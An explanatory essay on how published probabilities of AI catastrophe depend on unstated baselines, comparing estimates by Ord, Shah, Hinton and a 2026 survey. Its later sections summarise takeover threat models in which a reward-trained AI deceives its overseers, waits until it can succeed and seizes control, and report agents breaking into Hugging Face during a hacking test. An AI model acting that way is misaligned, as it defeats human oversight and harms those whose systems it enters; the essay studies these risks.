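# Business-as-usual and all-things-considered probabilities of AI catastrophe

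## The two questions behind one probability

People who study the dangers of artificial intelligence often estimate the probability that it will cause a catastrophe. This estimate is informally called p(doom), and people usually give it without defining "doom" or listing their assumptions. The word tends to mean one of two kinds of event. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. An AI takeover is AI systems gaining lasting control over the world against human wishes. A takeover would very likely be an existential catastrophe, but one could also happen without a takeover, for instance if a dictator used obedient AI systems to make his rule permanent.

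Even people who agree on what counts as a catastrophe may be answering different questions when they give its probability. One question is how likely catastrophe is if nobody changes course, and the other is how likely it is given what people will probably do. The same person can consistently answer 1 in 3 to the first and 1 in 6 to the second.

The business-as-usual probability is the probability of catastrophe if efforts to prevent it do not go beyond a stated level. Without that level the figure has no definite meaning. The all-things-considered probability is the probability of catastrophe with every expected response counted, weighted by how likely it is and how effective it would be. A response is anything people do to lower the risk: safety research, company safeguards, laws, treaties, pauses. (Some writers also use "all-things-considered" for an estimate that a person has adjusted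 towards the opinions of others, which is a different sense.)

For some hazards, the two answers are similar. Nobody can do much about a supervolcano, so it makes little difference whether an estimate accounts for people's efforts to prevent a catastrophe. With AI, people create the hazard and can also restrain it, so the answers can differ greatly.

### Ord's one in six

*The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's future by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, is a clear early example of one person giving both answers. Ord put the total existential risk over the coming century at about 1 in 6, which he compared to Russian roulette. He gave numbers because a phrase like "a grave risk of human extinction" could mean anything from 1 percent to 99 percent. Table 6.1 breaks the total down by source. Unaligned AI, roughly AI whose goals do not match human values, is the largest entry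 at 1 in 10. Engineered pandemics are next among the named technologies at 1 in 30, while nuclear war and climate change are at 1 in 1,000 each.

These are chances of existential catastrophe, which for Ord includes extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia. In *Why is Toby Ord's likelihood of human extinction due to AI*, a LessWrong forum discussion, the person asking mistook the 1 in 10 for the chance of human extinction, and a reply pointed out that Ord's figure for extinction must be lower. What counts as "unaligned AI" is less clear. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Michael Aird (2020) could not tell whether the entry covers only AI systems seizing control, which Ord finds the most plausible scenario, or also includes people misusing powerful systems and a slow handover of power to machines.

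Ord explained where the 1 in 10 comes from in Wiblin, Koehler and Harris's interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (2020). He gave about a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century. If they do, he gave an 80% chance that humanity gets through the transition still in charge of its future, which leaves a 20% chance that it does not. Multiplying,

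0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

The 50% matches surveys of the public and what he took to be the typical view of AI experts. For the 20%, he drew on the views of people trying to align AI with human values, who find the work extremely difficult and are not that hopeful about it.

This arithmetic doesn't show which of the two questions it answers. A 20% chance of losing control could describe a world where alignment research stays as small as it was in 2020, or one where governments fund it heavily. In the text accompanying the table, Ord explains that his numbers already incorporate the possibility that humanity starts taking the risks very seriously. They are his best guesses of the chance that the threats materialise, taking humanity's responses into account. His estimates would have been "substantially higher" if he had assumed business as usual, which he describes as concern and resources staying where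 they are today.

He doesn't quantify "substantially" in that passage, but he says humanity was heading towards Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, and he thinks it will remove one before the time comes to pull the trigger. Two bullets in six chambers make a 1 in 3 chance. He told Wiblin and colleagues that the 1 in 6 is "not a business as usual estimate", and that his best guess for business as usual is about 1 in 3 this century, if people mostly keep ignoring the risks while humanity's power grows.

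Someone who read only the book's opening chapter could miss this. That chapter presents the 1 in 6 as Ord's judgement given everything he knows, without a baseline for comparison. The nearest hint comes a page earlier, where Ord expects humanity to survive even though he considers the dangers serious, since he thinks people will respond to them well enough.

Ord's doubling from 1 in 6 to 1 in 3 applies to total risk. He gave no business-as-usual figure for AI alone, either alongside the table or when he discussed his estimates and AI in the interview. Doubling his 1 in 10 for AI to 1 in 5 would assume that the expected responses shrink every risk in the same proportion, which he never claimed. A range can be inferred from his remarks, though no number in it is his own estimate. Removing the responses adds about 17 percentage points to his total, so the business-as-usual figure for AI would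 be between 1 in 10, if AI accounted for none of that increase, and a little over 1 in 4, if it accounted for all of it. The bottom of that range looks unlikely, because when Koehler asked what efforts he had in mind, Ord talked about unaligned AI and engineered pandemics, the two risks he rates highest.

In his 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord repeated his 1 in 10 estimate for AI and said that none of his main figures had changed much. He gave no new business-as-usual figure.

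### Why Ord counts the response

Ord's preference for the lower figure rests partly on what the word "probability" means. He told Wiblin and colleagues that a probability is normally a best guess of the chance that something happens. A guess that depends on certain trends continuing is less clear, because someone has to specify which trends, and whether they stay at the same level or keep to the same trajectory. He found business as usual "quite hard to define". When Koehler checked whether he meant continuing with roughly the present effort or making no effort at all, he said he meant continuing with the present effort.

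Ord also argues in the book that a table of business-as-usual numbers would have overstated the chance that humanity actually suffers a catastrophe. A reader who sees "1 in 3 this century" will naturally mistake it for his forecast, which is lower.

The point about misleading readers seems right for a table that people will read as a list of predictions. The point about definitions is weaker. A doctor can give a patient a sound probability for how an illness will run without treatment, provided she says what "without treatment" covers. The response-inclusive figure also has a vague part that is harder to see, a forecast of what governments, companies and researchers will do over a hundred years. Ord acknowledged some of this. He said that estimates that account for whether people follow the author's advice bring their own challenges, and that "in some sense" the headline figure should perhaps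 be 1 in 3, because that is roughly how much risk humanity could eliminate if it responded very well.

Ord gives several reasons to expect a response. He told Wiblin and colleagues that as AI and biotechnology mature, people will see signs of their power that are impossible to ignore, and that near misses will probably make some of them take the risks seriously. He hoped that people who were already worried would alert the world sooner. He also thought the case for concern could persuade almost anyone if its advocates stopped talking about tiny probabilities multiplied by astronomical numbers of lives and talked instead about the loss of everything people value. In the book, Ord adds a more general reason for hope, that human action can address the risks it creates.

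These are reasons to expect some response, but not necessarily a large one, and later in the interview Ord gave reasons to expect less. He thought the obvious danger of an AI system would do less than one would hope to deter people from finishing it or turning it on. Nuclear weapons were obviously dangerous too, and some decision-makers considering whether to renew their arsenals counted mutual destruction in the weapons' favour. With AI, he expected the evidence to stay uncertain, so that one developer puts the chance of disaster at 50% and another at 2%. The developer who says 2% would go ahead, under economic or military pressure, whatever the others think.

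Presumably the 1 in 10 reflects both the hope and the worry, but Ord does not show how much weight he gives each, which matters to anyone who wants to use the figure. Suppose a reader agrees with Ord about the technology and what would happen if efforts stayed as they are, but expects much less of governments. That reader should accept his business-as-usual figure and reject his all-things-considered one as too low.

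### Neither figure is the real one

With two numbers from the same person on the table, it is natural to ask which of them is the real risk. A driver is heading for a bend:

If she does not steer, she is likely to crash.
She is unlikely to crash, because she will steer.

Both statements are true of the same driver at the same time. Steering is worth doing because not steering is dangerous, and a passenger should still believe that a crash is unlikely. A passenger would confuse the two by calling the bend harmless because cars nearly always get round it, or by refusing to get in after learning what happens to a car that nobody steers.

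The probabilities in the driving example are easier to estimate than those for AI. Drivers have taken a great many bends, so there is good evidence on how often they steer and how well steering works, whereas we have to guess the equivalents for AI.

Ord's 1 in 3 and 1 in 6 answer different questions, so the distinction between them matters even though both numbers are rough. The roughness is a fair objection to reading much into a factor of two. Ord warns in the caption to Table 6.1 that each estimate could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower, and Aird thought even this suggested more precision than the subject allows. But if researchers discovered tomorrow that aligning AI is much harder than Ord supposed, both numbers would probably go up, and there would still be a gap between them. Reducing the roughness may take decades of research, but an estimator can remove the ambiguity in one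 sentence by stating which question she was answering, which she presumably knows.

### Notation

Three quantities are enough to write the distinction down.

| Quantity | For the driver | For AI |
|---|---|---|
| P(catastrophe given no response) | Chance of a crash if she does not steer | Chance of catastrophe if efforts do not go beyond the stated level |
| P(catastrophe given response) | Chance of a crash even though she steers | Chance of catastrophe even though people make the further effort |
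| P(response) | Chance that she steers | Chance that people make the further effort |

The business-as-usual probability is P(catastrophe given no response), where "no response" means that work on the problem continues at a stated level but does not rise above it. In Ord's version, that level is the concern and resources of 2020.

The all-things-considered probability, which is not in the table, is P(catastrophe) with no condition about the response. People can easily confuse it with P(catastrophe given response). The driver's chance of crashing when she steers covers skids and misjudged corners, while her overall chance of crashing also covers the possibility that she has fallen asleep and does not steer. Likewise, an all-things-considered probability of AI catastrophe must include the possibility that the response never comes.

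A response also counts only if it comes before the point of no return. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that, on his definition, an existential catastrophe happens when humanity passes that point, not when people die. For an asteroid, it would be the last moment when anyone could have launched a deflection mission or begun stockpiling enough food. A treaty that governments sign after AI systems have gained lasting control therefore belongs under "no response".

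In this notation, Ord's 1 in 3 is P(catastrophe given no response) for all existential risks together, and his 1 in 6 is P(catastrophe). He gave no number for P(response) or for the risk that would remain after the response he expects. He did say that humanity could "basically remove both" bullets, but that would take a much bigger response than the one he expects. "Response" can therefore mean efforts of very different sizes, so anyone who gives a value for P(response) has to say how much effort counts.

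## Finding out which baseline a published figure uses

Unlike Ord, many people who publish a probability of AI catastrophe don't say which baseline they used. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). He also said that Anthropic still has no plan for keeping superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) under human control. These remarks don't make clear whether his figure allows for the chance that someone finds a plan in time or is the risk if nobody does.

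A reader who mistakes which baseline a figure uses can draw the wrong lesson from it. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a collection of quotations that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objects in a footnote to giving one p(doom) instead of several that each assume a different response from society. Some people have a high number because they think the world mostly can't prevent a catastrophe, and others because they think it can but won't. The footnote warns that if most of them mean "won't" and everyone hears "can't", the numbers could discourage the efforts that would have averted the disaster.

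A reader can usually get some way towards identifying the baseline by working through a figure in this order:

1. Find the original question and the original answer, not somebody's report of them.
2. Look for words that set a baseline, such as "by default", "on the current path" or "without additional intervention", and for any other "if".
3. Ask whose efforts the figure leaves out and whose it keeps.
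4. Ask whether the estimator has adjusted for what other people think.
5. If the source gives no answer, record the baseline as unknown.

Words that suggest a particular baseline can mislead, because people use them loosely. Emad Mostaque, the founder of the AI company Stability AI, said the chance that AI wipes everyone out is a coin toss, "especially given the approach we are taking right now". He may have meant 50% if the approach stays the same, or 50% overall, with the present approach as one of his reasons.

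A forecast's condition can also rule out some responses without mentioning them. Paul Christiano, whom If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies also quotes, gave a 46% chance that humanity will have irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. His figure is conditional on people building such AI, so it leaves out any response that would stop them. A reader who thinks a long moratorium is likely can't use 46% as an unconditional forecast.

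An estimator's reasons sometimes show which baseline a figure uses. In September 2026, the developer of the speech-synthesis site 15.ai put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, arguing that humanity "will always find ways to intervene". That figure clearly takes human responses to the risk into account, although the developer used none of the usual labels.

Where there are no such clues, a figure is still roughly informative. Someone who says 40% does not think the danger is negligible, whichever question she was answering, but her figure can't settle a comparison in which a factor of two matters. Choosing whichever reading brings the figure closest to one's own assumes too much. *Stop talking about p(doom)*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the term is too ambiguous, and too much of an in-group signal, to help discussion, but that seems to undervalue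 the rough information the figures give.

### Shah's 90%

Rohin Shah's 2019 estimate is a good one to practise on, because a transcript of the original conversation exists and people soon restated his figure in several ways. Shah now heads the AGI safety and alignment team at Google DeepMind (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of what people can). In August 2019, three interviewers asked Shah, then a PhD student at Berkeley, why AI might turn out to be safe. The transcript is in *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), from AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop.

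Asya Bergal, one of the interviewers, asked Shah how likely he thought it was that "by default things go well, without additional intervention by us doing safety research". Shah said 80 to 90%, then "90%, maybe", and immediately worried that 90% was far too confident when nobody can predict the future. A 90% chance that things go well implies a risk of about 10%. The baseline appears only in Bergal's question, so anyone who quotes only Shah's answer leaves it out.

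Her wording makes this a business-as-usual figure, but it's unclear whose efforts to leave out. "Us" could mean the people in the room, the AI safety field, or everyone working to make AI safe. Only near the end of the interview did Shah clear this up, by describing a world where the AI safety field vanishes but its past work remains. That world still has conscientious AI researchers who weren't influenced by effective altruism or the rationality community, two movements closely tied to the field. He thought "we're still fine" there, because people would notice failures and correct them. He said this was the scenario he had been giving 90% for.

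Shah's figure "without additional intervention" still assumes that people will respond to problems with AI. His main reason for optimism was that he expected AI to improve gradually, so that systems would fail in smaller ways before they failed in ways that could kill everyone, and he expected researchers to fix the underlying problem instead of patching it and redeploying. He pointed to fairness, where someone noticed that AI systems were not particularly fair and a lot of research followed. He also thought that the institutions developing AI would be careful, since extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else.

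In the interview, Shah put the chance of doom at 70%, maybe more, if the most powerful AI went from below human level to vastly above it within a week, though he trusted that number even less than his others. The estimate suggests what he would say if nobody had time to correct anything. A reader who saw only that passage might report him as a pessimist.

People then restated the 90% in different words:

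| Where | Whose further work is left out | What has a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Bergal's question | "Us doing safety research or something like that" | Things go well |
| Shah, near the end of the interview | The AI safety field's, but not that of other conscientious AI researchers | "We're still fine" |
| AI Impacts' summary | That of "current longtermists" | AI systems do not cause human extinction by "adversarially optimizing against humans" |
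| Post announcing the interview on LessWrong | Not specified | AI systems are safe |

Longtermists are people who give great weight to how their actions affect the far future. "Adversarially optimizing" means that an AI system comes into conflict with humans because it pursues a goal at odds with what they want. The summary therefore covers only a lack of effort by longtermists and only disasters caused by this kind of conflict. The LessWrong wording is the easiest to remember but the least informative, since it leaves out who stops working and what kind of harm is meant.

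A LessWrong commenter who had been collecting estimates of AI risk complained that they were hard to compare because everyone seemed to include different things in the risk. The commenter also showed that the different wordings of Shah's estimate could not all be right. If there were a 90% chance that AI does not drive humanity extinct and also a 90% chance that AI is safe in every respect, there would be practically no chance of AI going badly in some way short of extinction. That seemed much too strong a claim to attribute to Shah.

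Shah replied that the wording about current longtermists was the best of those listed. He pointed to a transcript note he had requested after the conversation, which explained that he had considered only AI systems that pursue goals other than our own. He had narrowed the topic unintentionally, because that kind of risk came to mind first. Nobody had planned to publish the interview, so he was speaking to an audience of three. He also advised against taking the number too seriously. At another time of day, or with slightly different wording, he might have said 80% or 95%, though he doubted he would have said 70% or 99%.

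With those corrections, a careful table of estimates would list Shah's estimate, dated August 2019, as about 10% (perhaps 5 to 20%) for human extinction caused by AI systems working against humans, excluding further work by current longtermists but including other people's efforts. Shortening this to "p(doom): 10%" would omit details that each change what the number means.

Shah returned to the phrase "by default" in an interview recorded with Wiblin in December 2025. Wiblin said in his introduction that most people in AI safety think AI systems will probably end up with goals catastrophically different from humanity's unless there is a massive effort to prevent it. Shah disagreed, saying he knew of no "particularly compelling argument" that this happens by default, although he found it plausible enough to justify significant effort to avert it. One of his reasons was that developers were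 training models on tasks lasting a week at most. He thought such training would naturally teach models to pursue short-term rewards rather than form the ambitious long-term goals that would lead them to seek power.

These remarks don't establish that Shah was reaffirming his 90% figure. Someone who does not expect an outcome by default might put its chance at 10% or at 40%, and an AI having catastrophically wrong goals is a different event from extinction.

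The default may also differ, since Wiblin's is a world without a massive effort, whereas Shah's optimism depends partly on effort. Shah expects people to see problems coming and thinks they can already work on hard ones, such as overseeing systems more capable than themselves. He also told Wiblin that company safety teams, one of which he now runs, are probably the biggest force in making AI systems technically safe. If the people in the 2019 thought experiment stopped work today, the loss would presumably be greater than it would have been then.

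### Two senses of "all-things-considered"

AI Impacts' summary of Shah's view begins with the qualification "Before taking into account other researchers' opinions". His 90% is therefore an independent impression, meaning what a person believes from their own reasoning before adjusting for what other informed people think. An estimate that gives weight to those other opinions is a peer-adjusted estimate, which people also call "all-things-considered". Someone can allow for peers' opinions without allowing for expected responses, or the reverse.

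Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, has given two estimates of existential risk that differ only in whether he counts other people's views. In a June 2024 Q&A with METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, he said he actually thought the risk was more than 50%, but that he doesn't usually say so because other people think it is lower. Once he took into account "the opinions of everybody I know", he arrived at 10 to 20%. Lists of p(doom) figures sometimes label that lower range "all-things-considered". A reader who knew only the sense of that term that counts society's responses to the risk would conclude that Hinton expects safety work and regulation to remove more than half the danger, although he didn't say that.

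Sources often quote only one of Hinton's two figures. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes only the figure of more than 50%, correctly introducing it as his personal estimate. TechSpot quotes him giving a 10 to 20% chance that AI systems will take over, which he called "just a wild guess". Both quotations are genuine, but someone who read only the first would get a very different idea of how worried he is from someone who read only the second.

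Hinton's original statement still doesn't show which baseline he used. He went on to say that humanity has a good chance of surviving but had better think very hard about how. He may have assumed in his figures that people will do that thinking, or he may have assumed they won't and urged them to do it for that reason.

The gap between an independent impression and a peer-adjusted estimate can be much wider than Hinton's. In June 2025 a forum author named Liam assigned probabilities to eleven claims, any one of which would be a reason to reject the case for AI doom, such as that AGI isn't coming soon. He combined them into an "inside view" of 37.5%. That seemed far too high to him, so he lowered it for three reasons: people have often wrongly predicted the end of the world; superforecasters, who have a strong record of accurate predictions, put the risk much lower; and AI developers and government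 officials, who know things that outsiders don't, were not sounding the alarm. He called the result, 3.38%, his all-things-considered estimate.

Liam's estimate fell to less than a tenth of its starting value, but none of his three reasons concerns laws, safeguards, research or anything else people will do about AI. Two of them concern what other people believe. He had already allowed for some responses in the 37.5%. One of the eleven claims, as he interpreted it, was that humans would identify a misaligned AGI and stop it from taking over the world, and another was that researchers can work out how to align superhuman AI.

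The size of the discount proved fragile. One reader pointed out that Liam's adjustments would have kept the result below about 9% whatever he had thought of the eleven claims. Shapira, in *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, challenged the argument about insiders, and Liam moved to 8% before their debate was over. A year later he decided that his method had been a mistake. He dropped the discounts for failed prophecies and quiet insiders, and gave 60% of the weight to the superforecasters' median of 0.88% and 40% to his own inside view, which had risen to 42.22%:

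0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% ≈ 17.4%.

His inside view had gone up by less than 5 percentage points, yet his peer-adjusted estimate was about five times what it had been.

A two-by-two table can show the two allowances, with an extra row for figures whose baseline is unknown. Ord's figure of 1 in 10 for AI goes under peer-adjusted estimates because he drew on the views of AI experts and alignment researchers.

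| | Independent impression | Peer-adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Some or all further responses left out | Shah, about 10% | No example among these figures |
| Expected responses counted | Liam, 37.5% | Liam, 3.38%; Ord, 1 in 10 |
| Unknown | Hinton, over 50% | Hinton, 10 to 20% |

No standard discount converts a figure from one cell to another. Turning Shah's 10% into a peer-adjusted forecast would require accounting for longtermists' future work, which should lower the figure if that work helps at all. It would also require moving his estimate towards those of his peers. This could raise or lower it depending on whose opinions count, because he described himself as optimistic compared with alignment researchers and possibly pessimistic compared with the general public.

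Adjusting for other people's views can also make the baseline unclear. Suppose a researcher thinks the risk is 40% if nobody changes course, learns that her colleagues say 10%, and settles on 25%. If her colleagues were counting every expected response, her 25% is neither the risk if nobody changes course nor a forecast that includes those responses. She and her colleagues might not have disagreed in the first place. Liam's calculation similarly mixes two different events, because the superforecasters' 0.88% was for a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, which is not what he meant by doom.

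Comparing figures can also mislead readers about how much people agree. Shah said his figure differed greatly from the philosopher Will MacAskill's, but they found when they talked that they agreed on most things except how to weigh them together. He expected to have less in common with a random safety researcher who also said 90%.

These are good reasons for people to publish their independent impressions even if they act on their peer-adjusted estimates. When Shah's interview appeared on LessWrong, the person who posted it called his 90% chance of safety "unusually large". A reader asked for evidence, worried that such remarks could start an information cascade, in which people adopt a belief because others seem to hold it, making it look better supported than it is. The poster replied that the remark was a personal impression from conversations, largely with people in the San Francisco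 Bay Area who were concerned about AI risk. If Hinton had published only his 10 to 20%, others might have adjusted towards a number that already reflected their own opinions.

### A survey with no stated baseline

Surveys are harder to interpret than interviews because the questions are short and few respondents explain how they understood them. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for people who work on threats to humanity's future, polled people due to attend. They published the results for the 59 respondents who agreed to share their answers. These ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Nine people who answered 70% or more pulled up the mean.

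The question was "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" It doesn't include "by default" or "if current efforts continue", or any instruction to account for expected responses to the risk. It also doesn't mention AI. One respondent thought full extinction fairly hard to bring about, and put most of the probability on indirect effects of technological progress, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses. The 25% is therefore not strictly an estimate of AI risk, although respondents were clearly thinking about AI.

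Most respondents probably counted the responses to AI risk that they expected. People asked for the probability of an event normally give their best guess of whether it will happen, as Ord observed of his own estimates. The long time span also makes this more likely, because few people would imagine efforts staying at their February 2026 level until 2100 without being told to.

Some comments also sound like forecasts of what people will do. One respondent wrote that competition between companies and countries means that "we build superintelligence", and couldn't see how humans would keep control of it. The respondent was predicting that any efforts at restraint would fail. Another, answering a different question, hoped that a crisis short of catastrophe would provoke a strong reaction from society, and wanted to lay the groundwork for that reaction.

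This is still guesswork about what 59 people had in mind. Several respondents explained what they took "disempowerment" to mean, but no published comment on the question states a baseline. The same survey asked whether the field should direct more or fewer resources to various risks "on the current margin", and someone thinking about where extra effort is needed could easily picture the danger without that effort. The spread of answers doesn't settle which baseline respondents used, because someone who said 70% might have been pessimistic about what governments would do or might have left governments out of the estimate.

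It is also unclear whether the answers are independent impressions. Attendees wrote and read memos for the event, some about which risks deserve more attention. One of the people who ran the survey thought it likely that many had answered before engaging with the memos, but did not have the full data. Attendees also knew the field's opinions long before the summit, and some will have adjusted towards them out of habit.

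This survey should therefore be recorded as "baseline unknown, probably response-inclusive; peer adjustment unknown". The gap between its 25% and Shah's 10% doesn't by itself show that experts became much more worried between 2019 and 2026. The survey also covers permanent disempowerment and causes other than AI, so it should produce a higher number even if nobody had changed their mind. The baselines probably differ too, which would lower the survey's figure relative to Shah's, because Shah left out some people's future work and the respondents probably counted everyone's. The organisers could have removed the uncertainty about the baseline by adding a few words to the question or by asking for two probabilities.

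## Specifying what "no change of course" means

To give a business-as-usual probability that others can use, a forecaster has to specify whose effort to limit, at what level, and from what date. People use "business as usual" both for a world where every safety researcher gives up tomorrow and for one where the safety field keeps growing as it has been while governments pass no new laws. The first world is far more dangerous than the second.

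It helps to decide first who is assumed not to change course. Ord assumed this of humanity as a whole, whereas Shah assumed it only of the AI safety field. A forecaster could also assume it only of governments, only of companies or only of a single organisation.

The next choice is the level. The table below describes five, with one forecaster's probability of an AI takeover by 2100 at each. The forecaster and her figures are fictional.

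| Level | What happens | Invented figure |
|---|---|---|
| All safety work stops | Nobody does anything further to make AI safe, although past results remain | 60% |
| Effort stays at today's amount | People do as much as they do now and no more | 40% |
| Effort grows on its present trend | The field and its budgets keep growing at their recent rate | 30% |
| People carry out announced measures | Effort follows its trend, and companies and governments also do what they have promised | 27% |
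| One group's additional work disappears | That group stops, and everyone else responds as the forecaster expects | 22% |

Her figure is 20% once she counts every response she expects. Her view of the technology is the same in all five rows, but she could correctly claim that people's responses will remove two-thirds, half or about a tenth of the risk, depending on which row she compares with that 20%.

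A total stop to safety work is hard to imagine, because companies do some of it to sell their products. Customers won't pay for a coding assistant that deletes their files, so even a company with no interest in preventing a catastrophe would train it not to. This level is mainly useful as an upper limit.

A forecaster who assumes that safety effort stays at today's amount has to say how she measures it. If the number of safety researchers stays the same while the AI industry doubles in size, their share of the workforce halves, so she has to specify whether the number or the share stays fixed. She also has to decide how to account for AI systems that help with the research, since they could let the same number of people get more done each year. If she instead assumes that effort follows its trend, she has to choose which years to measure the trend over, because a small field can double in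 two years but can't keep doing that for decades.

The announced-measures level assumes that every promise will be kept. This forecaster's all-things-considered figure is lower than her 27% because she also expects measures that nobody has announced yet. If she expected no new measures and many promises to be broken, it would be higher.

Unlike the other rows, the last row starts from everything the forecaster expects and removes one group's work, so it usually gives a figure close to her all-things-considered probability. Shah's 10% belongs in this row and Ord's 1 in 3 belongs in the second, which is one reason not to compare them directly.

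The last thing to specify is the date, which determines what "today's amount" refers to and which laws already exist. A forecaster can keep the same date for all her later estimates or move it forward each time, but she needs to say which.

### Three baselines in the literature

Few writers have spelled out a baseline for AI in any detail. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, did so in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022). Cotra argued that an AI takeover is more likely than not if three assumptions hold. The first is that companies race to build the most powerful models they can, without pausing before those models could defeat all of humanity. The second is that they make only a "naive safety effort", taking the most basic and obvious precautions against a takeover. The third is that training ever larger models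 on ever harder tasks, with people rewarding good results, is enough to produce AI that can do advanced scientific research by itself.

The "naive" company Cotra imagines still puts substantial work into making its model behave well. Its staff reward honesty and penalise deceit, look for bad behaviour, train it out, and check with fresh examples that it has gone. Eventually the model passes every safety test they can devise. She excludes methods that nobody had yet used to train leading models, such as giving feedback on a model's internal computation instead of its behaviour, or advanced techniques for helping humans supervise systems more capable than themselves.

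She expects this to fail because the people giving the rewards make mistakes. A model that understands these people well can sometimes get more reward by deceiving them than by being honest, so training pushes it towards looking safe. The company then has huge numbers of copies do research, which soon moves too fast for anyone to follow. At that point the model can get more reward by seizing control of the rewards than by pleasing people, and most other goals it might have acquired would also be easier to pursue without human control. The company penalises any early attempt it catches, which favours models that wait until they can succeed.

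Cotra adopted the assumptions about racing and naive safety "not because I believe they are true" but as a starting point for discussing how to reduce the risk. She had found that conversations about the chance of a takeover kept turning to how people would react to warning signs, and she wanted to set that subject aside. She calls a takeover the "best-guess default absent specific efforts to prevent it", which is easy to misquote as a forecast by leaving out the last six words.

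Her "more likely than not" isn't quite a business-as-usual probability either, because it also depends on the assumption about technology, which she found plausible but did not defend in the essay. Someone who thinks this kind of training will probably hit a limit could accept her whole argument and still give a low probability of takeover with no change of course.

In 2023, Holden Karnofsky, her colleague at the time, described a different baseline, which he called a "minimal-dignity" future. ("Dignity" here is a wry term for how well humanity handles the problem.) In this future, the communities and research fields focused on existential risk from misaligned AI hardly grow in size or influence and produce no very surprising insights. He thought humanity would still have a better than 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover.

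This constrains only one part of the world and leaves the rest free to act. To avoid lawsuits, AI companies might invest heavily in supervising their models accurately or in attacking them to find weaknesses. They might also train some AI systems to point out the dangers of others. If these fairly ordinary measures produced safe AI with roughly human abilities, that AI could itself do safety research or help persuade governments to set and enforce standards. Safety research could therefore increase enormously even if the field did not grow. Karnofsky allowed for all this, whereas Cotra ruled most of it out.

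Their conclusions are compatible, though easy to mistake for a disagreement. Even if both used the same baseline, a takeover could be more likely than not while humanity still had a better than 10% chance of avoiding one. Karnofsky himself sounds gloomy or hopeful depending on the condition. In *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, on his blog Cold Takes, he argued that disaster is likely "by default (in the absence of specific countermeasures)" if today's methods lead directly to powerful enough AI. His 10% is only a lower limit on the chance of success, so it is compatible with both that claim and a much smaller risk.

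Elsewhere on Cold Takes, Karnofsky explained why he often assumed that powerful AI would arrive in a world much like the present one. Estimates of the risk from misaligned AI ranged from about 1% to about 99%. This didn't surprise him, because so much depends on how large the safety field will be by then and how seriously people will take the danger. He compared his approach to asking where a ship is pointed now instead of where it will end up.

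The most recent of the three baselines is also the loosest. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, wrote that the "default trajectory" of AI development has a high likelihood of catastrophe. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to be able to halt AI development worldwide. Their default is close to a scenario they call "Light-Touch", in which private companies keep developing AI with very little government intervention. Companies race, developers release highly capable models for anyone to use, and hostile states steal the most advanced systems. The scenario does not include an international halt or the infrastructure governments would need to enforce one.

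It is less clear how much further safety work the default includes. Barnett and Scher say the US government may help companies protect their models from theft but otherwise leave the companies alone, and they don't specify how much safety research to assume. They also use "default" in a second sense when they call loss of control the default outcome of building superintelligence soon. That claim is about the technology, regardless of who builds it.

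They also don't expect the Light-Touch world to last. They think governments will get more involved as AI becomes important to military and economic power, so the default describes where the world is heading now, not where they expect it to end up. More government involvement wouldn't necessarily be safer. They consider the risk of losing control high in both the Light-Touch world and a US government project to build superintelligence first. They rate misuse as a smaller risk in the government project, but war and permanent authoritarian rule as greater ones. Someone who estimates the risk under business as usual should therefore not assume that every change of course would reduce it.

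| Baseline | Still happens | Left out | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2022 | Extensive work on models' everyday behaviour | Pauses in time, newer safety methods, vigilance about takeover | Takeover more likely than not, if the training method also works |
| Karnofsky, 2023 | Companies' own safety work, luck, later help from AI, possible new standards | Growth and surprising insights in the existential-risk field | Better than 10% chance of avoiding takeover |
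| Barnett and Scher, 2025 | Private development, racing, light regulation | An international halt and the means to enforce it | High likelihood of catastrophe |

By late 2026, parts of the two older baselines were out of date. When Cotra wrote, nobody knew how a leading company would react to a serious warning sign. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. Cotra's imaginary company would have penalised the behaviour and carried on, but OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, by its own account in the September post *Path to Astra*. The pause went beyond a naive safety effort. The assumption about racing may still hold, because OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run of this kind on 28 August, and nobody claims that its models could yet defeat humanity.

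Karnofsky took some comfort from the fact that the best models of early 2023 learned mainly by predicting text, with only a little reinforcement learning (training by reward), so they had few opportunities to be rewarded for deceiving anyone. He guessed that this would get worse, and it has, because developers now use far more reinforcement learning to train models to complete long tasks. But the British government has since set up the AI Security Institute, which tests leading models. The phrase "no growth in the field" is now ambiguous, since it could mean no growth from the level of 2023 or from the much higher level of 2026.

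### What happened to "business as usual" in climate research

Climate researchers have already had a dispute about a badly labelled baseline, RCP8.5, which was the highest emissions scenario in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2014 assessment. According to the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021), modellers developed it as a high-emissions scenario, but the scientific and popular literature widely described it as business as usual. Accounts of its purpose also differ. Inside Climate News' *Worst Case Climate Scenario Might Be (Slightly) Less Dire Than Thought* describes it both as a worst case of 5°C and as a way to show policymakers a "business as usual" world with little or no climate policy.

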